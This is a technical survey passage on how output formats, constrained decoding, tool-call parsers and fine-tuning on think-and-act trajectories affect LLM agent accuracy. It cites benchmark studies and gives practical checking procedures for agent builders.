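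Masking checks only the next token, so it can force a model that was about to explain a problem to make a valid but pointless call instead. The software may also reject a complicated schema outright, as the constrained decoder XGrammar did with most of the schemas Lu and colleagues gave it.

Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) reports that the Outlines library made Qwen3-4B up to six times slower. In the book *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026; not the Verma who criticized ReAct), generation on a newer system took only 1.05 to 1.27 times as long. The software, models and schemas all differed, so builders have to measure the slowdown on their own systems.

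A call can follow the schema and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this danger for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema". Luv Verma found that, on function-calling tasks, a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema didn't change their accuracy.

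### Why the reasoning field has to come first

Field order in a JSON object matters when a language model generates the object, even though most programs ignore it. The model writes from left to right, so if the action field comes first, it chooses the action before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning field can only justify that choice. The output still looks like a think-and-act template, and the builder still pays for the reasoning tokens.

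Tam and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, they found that every reply gave the answer before the reasoning. The model scored 1.8% on this task in JSON mode, compared with 56.7% in free text.

Removing the reasoning field can do similar damage. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o scored 17% on hard competition mathematics when the JSON format had room only for the answer, and 59% when it also had one reasoning field. The other three models lost less than five points without the reasoning field.

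A grammar can fix the order of the fields, which is a good reason to use one. Builders should check that none of their software sorts fields alphabetically, since that would put "action" before "reasoning" or "thought".

### The 2024 dispute

The argument about strict formats started with Tam and colleagues. They compared free text with three ways of getting structured output: JSON mode, instructions to follow a given schema, and a free-text answer that the model converted in a second step. They averaged each format's results over nine prompts. The table gives scores in percent for three of their five models. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and DDXPlus asks for the most likely of 49 diseases.

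| Task | Model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
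| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

For most models, answering in free text and then converting the answer to the required format scored almost the same as free text alone. Tam and colleagues conclude that format restrictions hurt reasoning, and that stricter ones generally hurt it more. On classification tasks, format restrictions often helped, perhaps because they narrowed the possible answers.

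Scores varied widely between prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 25.2% on last letters with a standard deviation of 29 points, so the wording of the request mattered at least as much as the decision to use JSON. Parsing errors also explain more of the lower scores in some cases than the paper's general conclusion suggests. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K with JSON instructions, but 60% of those outputs failed to parse. Llama-3-8B is a better example of damaged reasoning because it lost 42 points on last letters with almost no parsing errors.

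The main published reply came from Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software. In *Say What You Mean*, he points out that one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. He also objects that the researchers extracted answers with a second language model, which could handle sloppy formatting in free text. On one set of recorded Llama-3-8B outputs, a strict pattern search found the right answer 35% of the time, the second language model 57%, and a more flexible pattern search 61%.

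Kurt then reran the last-letter task on Llama-3-8B with a proper JSON prompt and an example. The model scored 73% without software enforcing the format and 77% with it. This shows that the drop to 7.6% was avoidable, but not that enforcement improves reasoning, since a four-point difference on 150 questions is well within chance.

In a later test in the original paper, stricter enforcement of the format also did better than looser enforcement. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% when OpenAI's newer interface enforced a full schema and 87% in JSON mode, compared with 94.6% in free text.

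### Do strict formats still reduce accuracy?

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, as well as writing tasks. Across the six open-weight models, asking for a format with a full description and examples lowered scores on the reasoning problems by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6.

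Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored slightly higher on average when the prompt only asked for a format.

Luv Verma found nearly the opposite on 200 GSM8K problems, with native thinking turned off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

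The disagreement comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. For the other two models, enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 and 4.4 points, roughly in line with the earlier study. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Requesting JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about nine points on competition mathematics but didn't lower it on grade-school problems.

Fan proposes that how much formatting hurts accuracy depends mainly on the difficulty of the task, because a model close to its limit has no capacity to spare for formatting. On hard mathematics, a long JSON schema reduced GPT-4o-mini's score from 62% to 34%, while a prose prompt asking for the same details reduced it only to 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. This result is shaky, since two later runs with the long schema gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's system.

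Token limits cause some apparent format effects. With the long schema, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, but about half its answers hit the token limit. With four times the limit, it scored 84%. Luv Verma initially measured a 27-point effect on Qwen3-8B, which arose because thinking was on and the model ran out of tokens before answering.

A better-supported explanation is that models reason less when they have to follow a format. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. In the extreme case, where the interface required a function call, GPT-4o-mini scored 10% on hard mathematics, compared with 60% in free text, because it wrote only the arguments, without any reasoning.

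Letting the model reason first recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but roughly doubled token use. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine free reasoning and formatting in one pass, by starting the constraint only when the model writes a trigger token. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

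Those later tests also suggest that masking itself does little harm. Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning and the request for JSON the same, and found that enforcing the format raised Qwen3.5-9B's last-letter score from 89.6% to 91.6%. Their grammar also required the answer to have exactly four letters, so some of the gain came from fixing the answer's length. In *STAGE* (2026), which tested extracting facts from a document, a grammar made Qwen3-4B's output valid more often but lowered the accuracy of the extracted values from 69% to 67%.

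None of these reasoning tests involves an agent acting over many turns. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of what makes an action correct. For agents, the evidence is strong enough to justify putting a free-form thinking block before a strict action block, but not to estimate reliably how many points this will keep them from losing.

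### Matching the format the model was trained on

A small experiment in *Lucy* (Dao, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the position of a few tags can matter. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 500 factual questions, along with the web searches and results that another agent had already recorded for each one, and asked only for the final answer. They kept the information the same but changed where the tool calls and results appeared relative to the model's think tags.

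| Where the tool calls and results appeared | Accuracy (%) | Problem observed |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary chat turns | 81.6 | None reported |
| All in a think block left open for the model to continue | 82.2 | None reported |
| All in a closed think block | 77.4 | The model tried to call tools |
| Calls outside, results inside a think block | 73.8 | Empty answers |
| A separate think block for each result | 63.0 | Empty answers |

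The worst layout scored about 19 points lower than the best, even though the model was given the same facts. The reported problems were empty answers and unwanted tool calls, so the layout seems to have led the model to write the wrong kind of output next. Qwen3's usual format puts tool results in a new turn after the thinking block closes, so a result inside the block looks like something the model wrote itself.

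This is a good reason to use the model's own format, but the experiment doesn't show that every departure from it is harmful. An unusual layout scored highest, although it beat ordinary chat turns by just three questions. The experiment also tested only the last step of each task, so it doesn't show whether these layouts would affect which searches the model chooses.

Other results fit the same explanation. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced an XML grammar, but none when it enforced JSON. With XML, the model wrote placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. They suspect that the model's training in structured output covered mainly JSON.

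In a function-calling test by Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% in its official tool-call format and 24% in the researchers' own JSON layout. Qwen-2.5 7B appears to do better with the JSON layout, scoring 63% compared with 53% in the tool-call format. But the paper lists identical tool-call scores for Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.2 3B in every category, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.

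### Models with a built-in place to reason

A model with native thinking and function calling already has something close to a think-and-act template. Qwen3, for example, uses one pair of tags for thinking and another for tool calls. Claude's interface also lets the model write ordinary text alongside a tool call. Fan reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved hard mathematics problems about as well this way as in free text.

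This separation seems to protect the reasoning from the format. Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models with thinking on and averaged their scores over the four formats. On each reasoning benchmark, the models either beat their free-text scores or fell at most three points short. At most about 3% of the sentences in their thinking mentioned the format.

A hand-written ReAct template gives a model with built-in reasoning and native tool calls a second place to reason and a second way to act. The model might make a native call while the parser searches the text for "Action:", or write the action as text while the program waits for a native call. It might also continue past the action and invent the observation unless the program stops generation in time.

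In a forum post, *Official Agent Strategy*, a user of the agent-building platform Dify describes problems like these. With the platform's ReAct template, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 often printed the action and observation as text, and sometimes gave a final result without the tool running. This is one person's report, and the post doesn't establish the cause, but builders can easily check their own logs for the same problems.

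The parser has to match the model as well. Luv Verma tested a reasoning model that placed its tool calls in a special format, using a parser built for plain JSON. The model appeared to get only 10.5% of calls right. It also appeared to refrain from unnecessary calls 97.5% of the time, because the parser didn't detect the model's calls.

### A decision procedure

1. If the model has native thinking and native function calling, use both and leave out the hand-written "Thought" and "Action" labels.
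2. If it has neither, use tags for free-form text and commands, or a small JSON object for short structured arguments. Consider code if the agent often needs loops or several tools in one turn, and only if it can run in isolation.
3. Put the reasoning before the action, and set the token limit high enough for both.
4. Start with an instruction and one retry, and count failures per turn. If too many remain, constrain the action block and leave the thinking block free.
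5. Compare constrained and unconstrained versions on real tasks, with the same prompt and the parser that the agent will actually use. Count correct actions as well as valid ones.
6. If a weaker model without native thinking still loses accuracy on hard tasks, let it answer freely and convert the answer in a second call.

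## Checking that the software reads the actions the model writes

A builder has to know that the model's actions reach the environment before comparing formats or training on one. Software can lose a function call without reporting an error, and the log then looks as if the model never made the call. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) measured how much this can distort benchmark scores and training.

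### From text to score

The serving software, which runs the model and answers requests, uses a chat template to turn the conversation and the tool schemas into the model's input text. (A think-and-act template, by contrast, is a format for the model's output.) The model then generates text, a parser looks for a tool call in it, the agent program executes the call, and the benchmark scores the result.

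Suppose the model writes this, in an invented example:

```
The plate is dirty, so I'll wash it first.
{"name": "go_to", "arguments": {"place": "sinkbasin 1"}}
```

A parser that accepts calls only inside a specific pair of tags finds no calls in this output. The server returns a success status, the text and an empty list of calls. The agent program would get the same empty list if the model had just chatted to the user, so it may end the run before the plate is clean.

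Wang and Sang write Y for the generated text and P(Y) for the action the parser returns. C(Y) is 1 if an independent check finds an intended call in the text. They call an action masked when

C(Y) = 1 but P(Y) = ∅.

Benchmarks normally record only P(Y) or its consequences, so they can't distinguish a masked action from no action.

The chat template and the parser must use the same format, but the operator often chooses them separately. The serving software vLLM has a separate option for each, as its *Tool Calling* guide explains. A model's name doesn't reliably indicate which parser it needs. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing* page lists Qwen2.5 under a parser called Hermes, but Qwen3-Coder under a different one.

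### Two settings that only work together

Wang and Sang tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with the Hermes parser as their baseline, because vLLM's documentation recommends it for Qwen2.5 models in general. Hermes reads JSON inside "tool_call" tags, but the Coder model tends to put its JSON in an ordinary code block. A user had already reported the problem and written a replacement parser that reads calls inside "tools" tags. The replacement comes with a chat template whose examples show the model how to write calls in that format.

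The researchers ran all four combinations on 200 tasks from BFCL and counted the first responses that the parser could read.

| | Original chat template | Replacement chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement parser | 0 | 196 |

The new parser needs tags that the model writes only with the new chat template, and the Hermes parser looks for different tags. So a developer who tried the two fixes one at a time would have concluded that neither helped.

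With both changes, the official score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on a subset of simple Python calls and from 0.00 to 0.19 on a subset of longer tasks. The model's weights did not change. No baseline request returned an error, and 166 of the 200 baseline responses contained a JSON call to an available tool.

The new chat template also changed what the model read, so it might have improved the calls as well as making them readable to the software. To check, Wang and Sang ran a more tolerant extractor over the 100 saved baseline responses to the simple tasks. It recovered 97 calls, 92 of which passed BFCL's official checker. The baseline responses had scored zero, but they already contained nearly enough correct calls to match the 0.96 score.

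The same fault appeared in τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and edits a shop's database. Replacing the chat template and parser raised the number of executed tool calls from 0 to 636 across 115 retail tasks, with at least one call in 103 of them. The agent still solved only 10 of the 115 tasks, up from 7, a difference well within chance (p = 0.25). The 7 tasks it had solved without any calls presumably required no change to the database.

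A mismatch can also hide differences between models. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and a tool for testing code. With Hermes, the server reported no calls at any size. An automatic check of the raw text found calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 outputs as the models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a hand-labelled sample, about a tenth of the outputs the check flagged weren't real calls, but that error is too small to remove the trend. With Qwen3 models, whose format matches Hermes, the check found at most two unparsed calls per 100 problems.

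Hermes itself worked as designed. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 saved responses and found none that it should have accepted but didn't.

### Thoughts that led to the wrong tool

Llama-3.1-8B made a different error on the same 100 programming problems. Its only tool was `run_tests`, which takes a complete program and reports whether it passes. In 23 cases the model instead called the function it was supposed to write, such as `check_password_strength`. The parser could read these calls, so the first count included them and came to 97, but only 74 of the calls went to `run_tests`.

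Wang and Sang tried several remedies. The table gives the number of problems out of 100.

| Set-up for Llama-3.1-8B | Called the wrong tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling, short tool description | 23 | 49 |
| Fuller tool description | 22 | 49 |
| Written thoughts before the call | 59 | 24 |
| Official chat template | 22 | 44 |
| Official chat template, strict calls | 0 | 61 |
| ReAct | 0 | 80 |

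Telling the model to reason about the problem, its edge cases and the algorithm before calling `run_tests` made things much worse. Reasoning about a password checker may make the model more likely to write the checker's name next, much as long reasoning led Qi's small models to call functions that weren't on the list. A thinking block can therefore harm an agent by making it more likely to write an action that looks like a call but does nothing.

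The strict setting uses constrained decoding to allow only the names of available tools. This eliminated the error and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. Unlike the repair for Qwen2.5-Coder, which recovers a valid call that the parser missed, this one changes what the model writes.

The researchers didn't test the thoughts together with strict calls. That would have been the most useful test for someone choosing a template, because it could have shown whether the reasoning helps once the model can no longer name the wrong tool.

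### How much of ReAct's lead came from the interface

Part of ReAct's lead over basic function calling came from faults in the function-calling interface. With Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct solved 80 problems and basic function calling solved 49, a lead of 31 points. Fixing the interface reduced that lead to 19 points. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the fix reduced ReAct's lead from 21 points (74 to 53) to 12.

The remaining lead holds up better for Qwen than for Llama. Because the study makes 27 statistical comparisons, Wang and Sang require a p-value below about 0.00185 instead of the usual 0.05, a rule they adopted after seeing the results. Llama's 19-point lead narrowly misses that threshold, at p = 0.0019. It also came from the first 100 problems, which weren't a random sample, and it shrank to about 7 points on 300 randomly chosen ones. Qwen's lead on the random set was about 14 points and easily meets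 the threshold.

Most runs were single samples at temperature 0. When Wang and Sang repeated the Llama comparison three times at a higher temperature, ReAct solved 72 problems each time, and strict function calling solved 62, 66 and 57. The last run included a failed request.

They also compared the two formats on only the problems where the parser had read a call from both. ReAct led by 63 to 56 out of 83 problems on Qwen, a gap that could be chance, and by 78 to 60 out of 96 on Llama. But the interface determines which problems are included, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format.

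Even ReAct's more robust lead on Qwen may not be due to its written thoughts, because the ReAct prompt also let the model submit code in an ordinary code block, whereas a function call required the whole program inside a JSON string, with every quotation mark escaped. Both models date from 2024 and lack native thinking, so the result is also weak evidence against using native function calls with a current reasoning model.

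Repairing Qwen's interface raised the number of problems with a parsed call from 0 to 84. The number of problems solved rose from 53 to 62, but this gain was not significant, and neither was a gain from 160 to 178 on the 300 random problems after the correction.

### Training through a broken parser

During reinforcement learning, a mismatch between the parser and the model's output format affects both the model's score and what it can learn from. Wang and Sang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems twice, for 150 steps each time, changing only the parser. With the broken parser, the model wrote 8,689 outputs that looked like calls to the test tool, but the software executed only 10 calls. With the right parser, the software executed 16,844.

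The trained models then tried 542 new problems, with software running their code and returning the test results automatically. Both runs started with 430 problems solved. The model trained with the broken parser still solved 430 at the end, and the other solved 427. In a second evaluation, where the models had to call the tool themselves, both solved 248, compared with 239 for the untrained model. They called the tool on about 50 of the 542 problems.

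Wang and Sang stress that they ran one seed of one model and trained only a small set of added weights. With the repaired parser, the interval for the first comparison runs from 1.8 points worse to 0.7 points better, and the interval for the second from 3.5 points worse to 3.5 points better. Neither interval includes variation between training runs.

The task may explain why thousands of extra tool calls made no detectable difference. The reward depended only on the final program, so a model can learn to write better code without using the tool. The untrained model already solved 418 of the 542 problems on its first attempt, and test feedback helped it solve only 12 more. In ALFWorld, nothing happens until the game receives a command, so the same parsing fault would leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from.

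The experiment also showed that the training software used its own parser, so installing the right one in vLLM changed nothing. It also showed that one of the software's metrics had a name ending in "tool_calls" but recorded seconds.

### Other places where an action gets lost

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case similar to Qwen's. A developer running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM got 218 successful tool calls from a set of requests that produced 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The main cause was that vLLM left the marker that opens the assistant's turn out of the prompt, so the model often continued the text without making a call. No parser could have recovered those calls, because the model never wrote them. A second fault put stray code into the conversation history, and a third made the parser discard valid calls whose ID lacked an expected prefix. After the repairs, successful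 calls rose to about 1,000.

Mismatches between model output and hand-written templates are a common source of bug reports. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bugs that appeared only when a model responded in a particular way. In 49 of them, the output didn't fit the format the parser expected. For example, one LangChain user's program crashed because the model replied with a greeting instead of "Thought" and "Action" lines. Of the 49 bugs, 21 caused crashes and 19 caused no visible error. The share of silent failures is probably higher in practice, since people can only report bugs they notice.

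Extra reasoning can cause the same failure. In a case from *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose the right set of instructions to load, but wrote its analysis, its plan and the action in one JSON object. The program accepted only a bare action, so it rejected the whole object. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports that 25 of 26 failures by two capable models in more elaborate agent programs were format violations, mainly because the models added explanations.

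An action can also go wrong after the parser has read it correctly. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found that one program turned a request to scroll down five clicks into one to scroll up by 600. Another program executed only the first of several tool calls and silently dropped the rest.

The last thing to check is the scoring code. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) scored the same 50 saved outputs from a small security model with two parsers. The model scored 0% on identifying threats with the strict parser, which looked for "THREAT_TYPE" when the model had written "Threat Type", and 76% with the tolerant one. It scored 58% with both parsers on severity, a field whose name matched. Garware and Zisad attribute the whole 76-point gap to the field name, but their tolerant parser also merged detailed threat labels into broad categories,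 so some of the gain may come from more lenient scoring.

### A checking procedure

1. Save the exact prompt and the raw output before any parser changes it, along with the versions of the model, chat template and parser. Don't shorten the outputs. Wang and Sang kept only the first 4,000 characters, which cut off 18 of the 100 first responses from their largest model.
2. Send a request with one obvious right call, such as going to sink 1, and check the tool's name and arguments. Then repeat it with the setting that requires a call. Success only in the second case suggests a problem with ordinary calls, but success in both doesn't prove that every call will parse.
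3. On the real tasks, count the outputs that contain call-shaped text, the parsed calls, the calls to a tool that exists, the executions and the returned observations.
4. Read some outputs from each group. In Wang and Sang's validation, a human annotator often overlooked calls that came after a long block of code.
5. Run the saved outputs through the deployed parser again, and then through a more tolerant one. The tolerant parser must not use the answer key to choose between possible calls.
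6. If it recovers calls, find a chat template and parser made for each other, replace both, and run the tasks again.

For step 2, a comparison with the developer's own service is even better when one exists. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes such a test, which Moonshot publishes for its models. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends the official prompts to another provider and compares the resulting calls with saved results from Moonshot.

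The first count that drops narrows down the fault.

| What the logs show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| No call-shaped text | The prompt: does it contain the tools and the marker for the assistant's turn? If so, the model may really have declined |
| Call-shaped text but no parsed call | The match between chat template and parser |
| Parsed calls but few executions | Tool names, arguments and limits on calls per turn |
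| Executions with strange results | The code that carries out the action |
| Correct results with a low score | The scoring parser |

Telling the model more firmly to use its tools can make an interface mismatch harder to diagnose, because the model may then seem less able as well as unwilling to use tools. When Wang and Sang made tool use compulsory for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with the mismatched interface, the parser still accepted no calls, and the number of solved problems fell from 31 to 15.

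### Parsing failure or failure to transfer

Suppose an agent trained to write commands inside action tags solves 80% of tasks in its usual program and 10% in a new one that expects function calls. The drop could mean that its planning depends on the old interface, or that the new program can't read the commands it writes. If the logs are full of sensible commands in the old tags, the planning may have transferred and only the format is wrong.

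If the prompt clearly described the new format and the agent kept using the old one, the agent failed to adapt, which is the kind of overfitting the Qwen team warned about. If the chat template left out the tools, or the parser was meant for another model, the tester made a mistake and the 10% is not evidence about transfer.

Replaying saved outputs can separate these explanations for tasks that need one call. It can't give a corrected score for longer tasks, because executing the first recovered call would have changed every later observation. For those tasks, the tester has to rerun the agent with a working interface and should report the new score next to the original.

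The same error can also make a template look better than it is. If an experiment removes the template from training but keeps a parser that looks for its tags, the agent without the template will score badly even if it chooses the same actions. The difference in scores can count as evidence for the template only if each version has a parser that can read its output.

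## Fine-tuning a model on example runs written in the template

Once the software can reliably parse an agent's actions, a builder can save successful trajectories, often from a stronger model, and fine-tune on them. Even small models learn to write in a think-and-act template this way, and they usually score higher on similar tasks. It is less clear whether the trained model's actions depend on what it writes in the thinking block, or whether the model can still work in another format.

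### What the loss rewards

Take one turn with context c (the instructions, history and current observation), reasoning r and action a. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example's tokens more probable by minimizing

L = −log p(r | c) − log p(a | c, r).

Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, including those in the tags, and every token counts equally. Each opening tag is the same in every example, so the model soon learns to predict it almost perfectly.

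The model can do well on the term p(a | c, r) without using its reasoning. If the history shows a dirty plate in hand and the goal is a clean one, the model can predict "go to sinkbasin 1" from the context alone, and its loss is as low as if it had derived the command from the reasoning. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model to follow the format and predict actions directly from the prompt, without making the action depend on the thinking block.

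Developers normally leave part of each trajectory out of the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the standard mask, which keeps reasoning, tool calls and final answers in the loss and excludes prompts and tool results. It warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) argues for putting observations, such as tool results, back into the loss, because predicting what follows an action teaches the model about consequences.

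Even with the standard mask, actions make up a small share of the tokens the model is trained on. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) reports token counts for a coding agent's training data. Context made up 83% of the tokens, reasoning in the supervised turns 11%, and actions less than 6%. In ordinary fine-tuning on this data, about two thirds of the supervised tokens would therefore train the model to copy the teacher's reasoning.

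### Early gains

The original ReAct experiments produced the first result in favour of training on the template. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories with correct HotpotQA answers. This training took ReAct from the worst of four methods to the best. The fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method used with the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method used with the 540B model.

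The written thoughts probably explain only part of the improvement, since fine-tuning on actions without thoughts also did much better than fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought. Yao and colleagues suggest that models without a search tool were learning to memorize facts, while models with one were learning to look them up.

Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, fine-tuned models on 500 successful HotpotQA trajectories that GPT-4 had produced in the ReAct format, with Google as the search tool. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 31.4% to 39.2% and Llama-2-7B's from 14.8% to 26.2%. The Llama models could not learn the format from 100 or 200 trajectories, whereas GPT-3.5 reached about 35% with 100.

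They then corrupted the search tool. Half the time, it returned either the word "None" or a random result from another search.

| GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA (exact match, %) | Normal search | "None" half the time | Random result half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with ReAct | 31.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuned on ReAct trajectories | 39.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuned on several methods | 41.0 | 36.4 | 38.4 |

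Random results lowered the prompted model's score by 28.0% and the fine-tuned model's by 5.1%. The fine-tuned model both scored higher and lost less, and the smaller loss is the kind of evidence that a claim about robustness requires. The 64% improvement in the paper's introduction compares only the two models' scores with random results, 37.2 and 22.6. Chen, Shu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the fine-tuned model lost less because GPT-4's trajectories already included useless searches and recoveries from them.

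But corrupting the tool changed only the content of the observations. The agent still had the same tool and wrote in the same format. Both models also wrote thoughts, so the comparison is evidence for fine-tuning. It can't show whether the template contributed anything, because it included no action-only model.

### Several methods in one format

FireAct's main proposal was to mix methods in the training data. It added 187 chain-of-thought solutions to the 500 ReAct trajectories, each rewritten as a single thought followed by an answer. It also added 47 long trajectories from Reflexion, a method in which the agent stops to assess its own progress. All the examples used the ReAct format, so the mixture varied the strategy but not the layout.

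On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 39.4% when fine-tuned on ReAct data alone, 41.0% with chain of thought added, 38.8% with Reflexion added, and 40.0% with all three. The standard error is about two points, so these differences are too small to mean much. The model did learn the strategies, since adding chain of thought cut the average run from 3.2 rounds to 2.7 and adding Reflexion lengthened it to 3.8. The best mixture also depended on the model, since adding chain of thought helped Llama-2 but hurt CodeLlama.

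Mixing methods looked better when the group trained on three question-answering datasets at once. Adding chain-of-thought examples raised GPT-3.5's score from 55.5% to 72.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. But it also increased the number of training examples from 1,344 to 2,470, so the gain could be due to the extra examples as much as to the mix of methods. Mixing did little to make the model more robust to random search results, which lowered the mixed model's score by 2.6 points and the ReAct-only model's by 2.0.

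The appendix contains a more worrying result about overfitting. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA trajectories, Llama-2-7B scored 34.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, when prompted with ReAct examples, but only 5.4% with direct-answer examples and 4.2% with chain-of-thought examples. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably not answering in the requested form at all. On Bamboogle, another set of search questions, it scored 35.2% with ReAct examples and zero with each of the other formats. The paper doesn't report how the model scored with those other formats before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have caused the whole failure.

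### Separating the format from the reasoning

*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group, tested a 7-billion-parameter FireAct model on other benchmarks. The model scored 9.3 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, while Llama-2-7B without the fine-tuning scored 27.4. The narrow set of training questions could explain the lower score just as well as the single training format could.

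They argue that agent training data entangles format with reasoning. During training on ReAct-style data with JSON arguments, the loss quickly fell to 0.04 on the format but stayed at 0.54 on the content. They conclude that the model overfits to the fixed structure and fails to learn the reasoning. The loss curves are weak evidence for this, because a model that had learned to reason well would show a similar difference. A label like "Thought:" is completely predictable, while a good thought can be worded in many ways.

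To fix this, they rewrote most of the data as ordinary conversation. The assistant explains in prose what it needs to do, instead of writing a block with "Thought", "Action" and "ActionInput" lines. An inserted message then asks it for the tool's arguments. The loss covers only the assistant's messages, so the model isn't trained to write the inserted requests. They kept 10% of the data in ReAct format because a small amount improved results. They also added 2,000 examples that explicitly ask for particular formats.

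Each ablation halved the data for one skill. "Retrieval" here means choosing the right function, and "understanding" means filling in its arguments.

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Tokens (millions) | T-Eval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct format | 19.2 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Conversation format | 37.3 | 64.9 | 27.9 |
| With half the reasoning data | 32.4 | 63.8 | 27.4 |
| With half the retrieval data | 36.2 | 65.3 | 29.0 |
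| With half the understanding data | 35.4 | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| With half the format-following data | 28.4 | 65.9 | 27.5 |
| Reweighted by skill | 18.1 | 66.3 | 28.5 |

Rewriting the data raised both scores but nearly doubled the number of training tokens. The reweighted version is better evidence because it scored 4.5 and 3.1 points higher than the ReAct data with slightly fewer tokens. The differences between the halved versions are too small to rank the skills with confidence, but halving the format-following data did little harm.

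A model trained on agent data can also use the template when nobody wants it. Chen, Liu and colleagues counted how often a model wrote "Thought:" or "Action:" when it should simply have replied. The model already did this 21.7% of the time before agent training, and conventional agent training reduced the rate only to 18.1%. Rewriting the data reduced it to 15.6%, and adding negative examples reduced it to 9.9%. In these examples, either the user asks for something that needs a tool and there isn't one, or tools are available but the user only wants to talk.

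### Does the trained model use its reasoning?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, tested directly for the shortcut that the loss permits. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on successful GPT-5.4 trajectories from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text game about school science) and BFCL. The prompts for the two games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, specified one pair of tags for reasoning and another for an action.

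At each checkpoint they obtained two actions for the same situation. The model produced the reasoned action after filling in its thinking block as usual. For the prompt action, they started the model's output with the opening action tag, so it had to act without thinking first. If training mainly teaches a model to reason its way to better actions, the reasoned action should improve more than the prompt action as training goes on.

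The advantage of reasoning before acting did not grow during training. On validation data, actions produced with and without reasoning both matched the reference more often over time, and they increasingly matched each other. On unseen tasks, reasoning raised the agents' success rate, but by roughly the same amount throughout training. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of actions from the same situation and preferred the reasoned action about as often at late checkpoints as at early ones. Its judgments agreed with human ones in 93 of 100 checked cases.

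A constant advantage can still become more valuable. Suppose reasoning raises success from 50% to 60% early in training and from 80% to 90% later. The gap is ten points both times, but reasoning prevents a fifth of the failures early on and half of them later. The flat gap therefore shows that much of the improvement is available without reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning has become useless.

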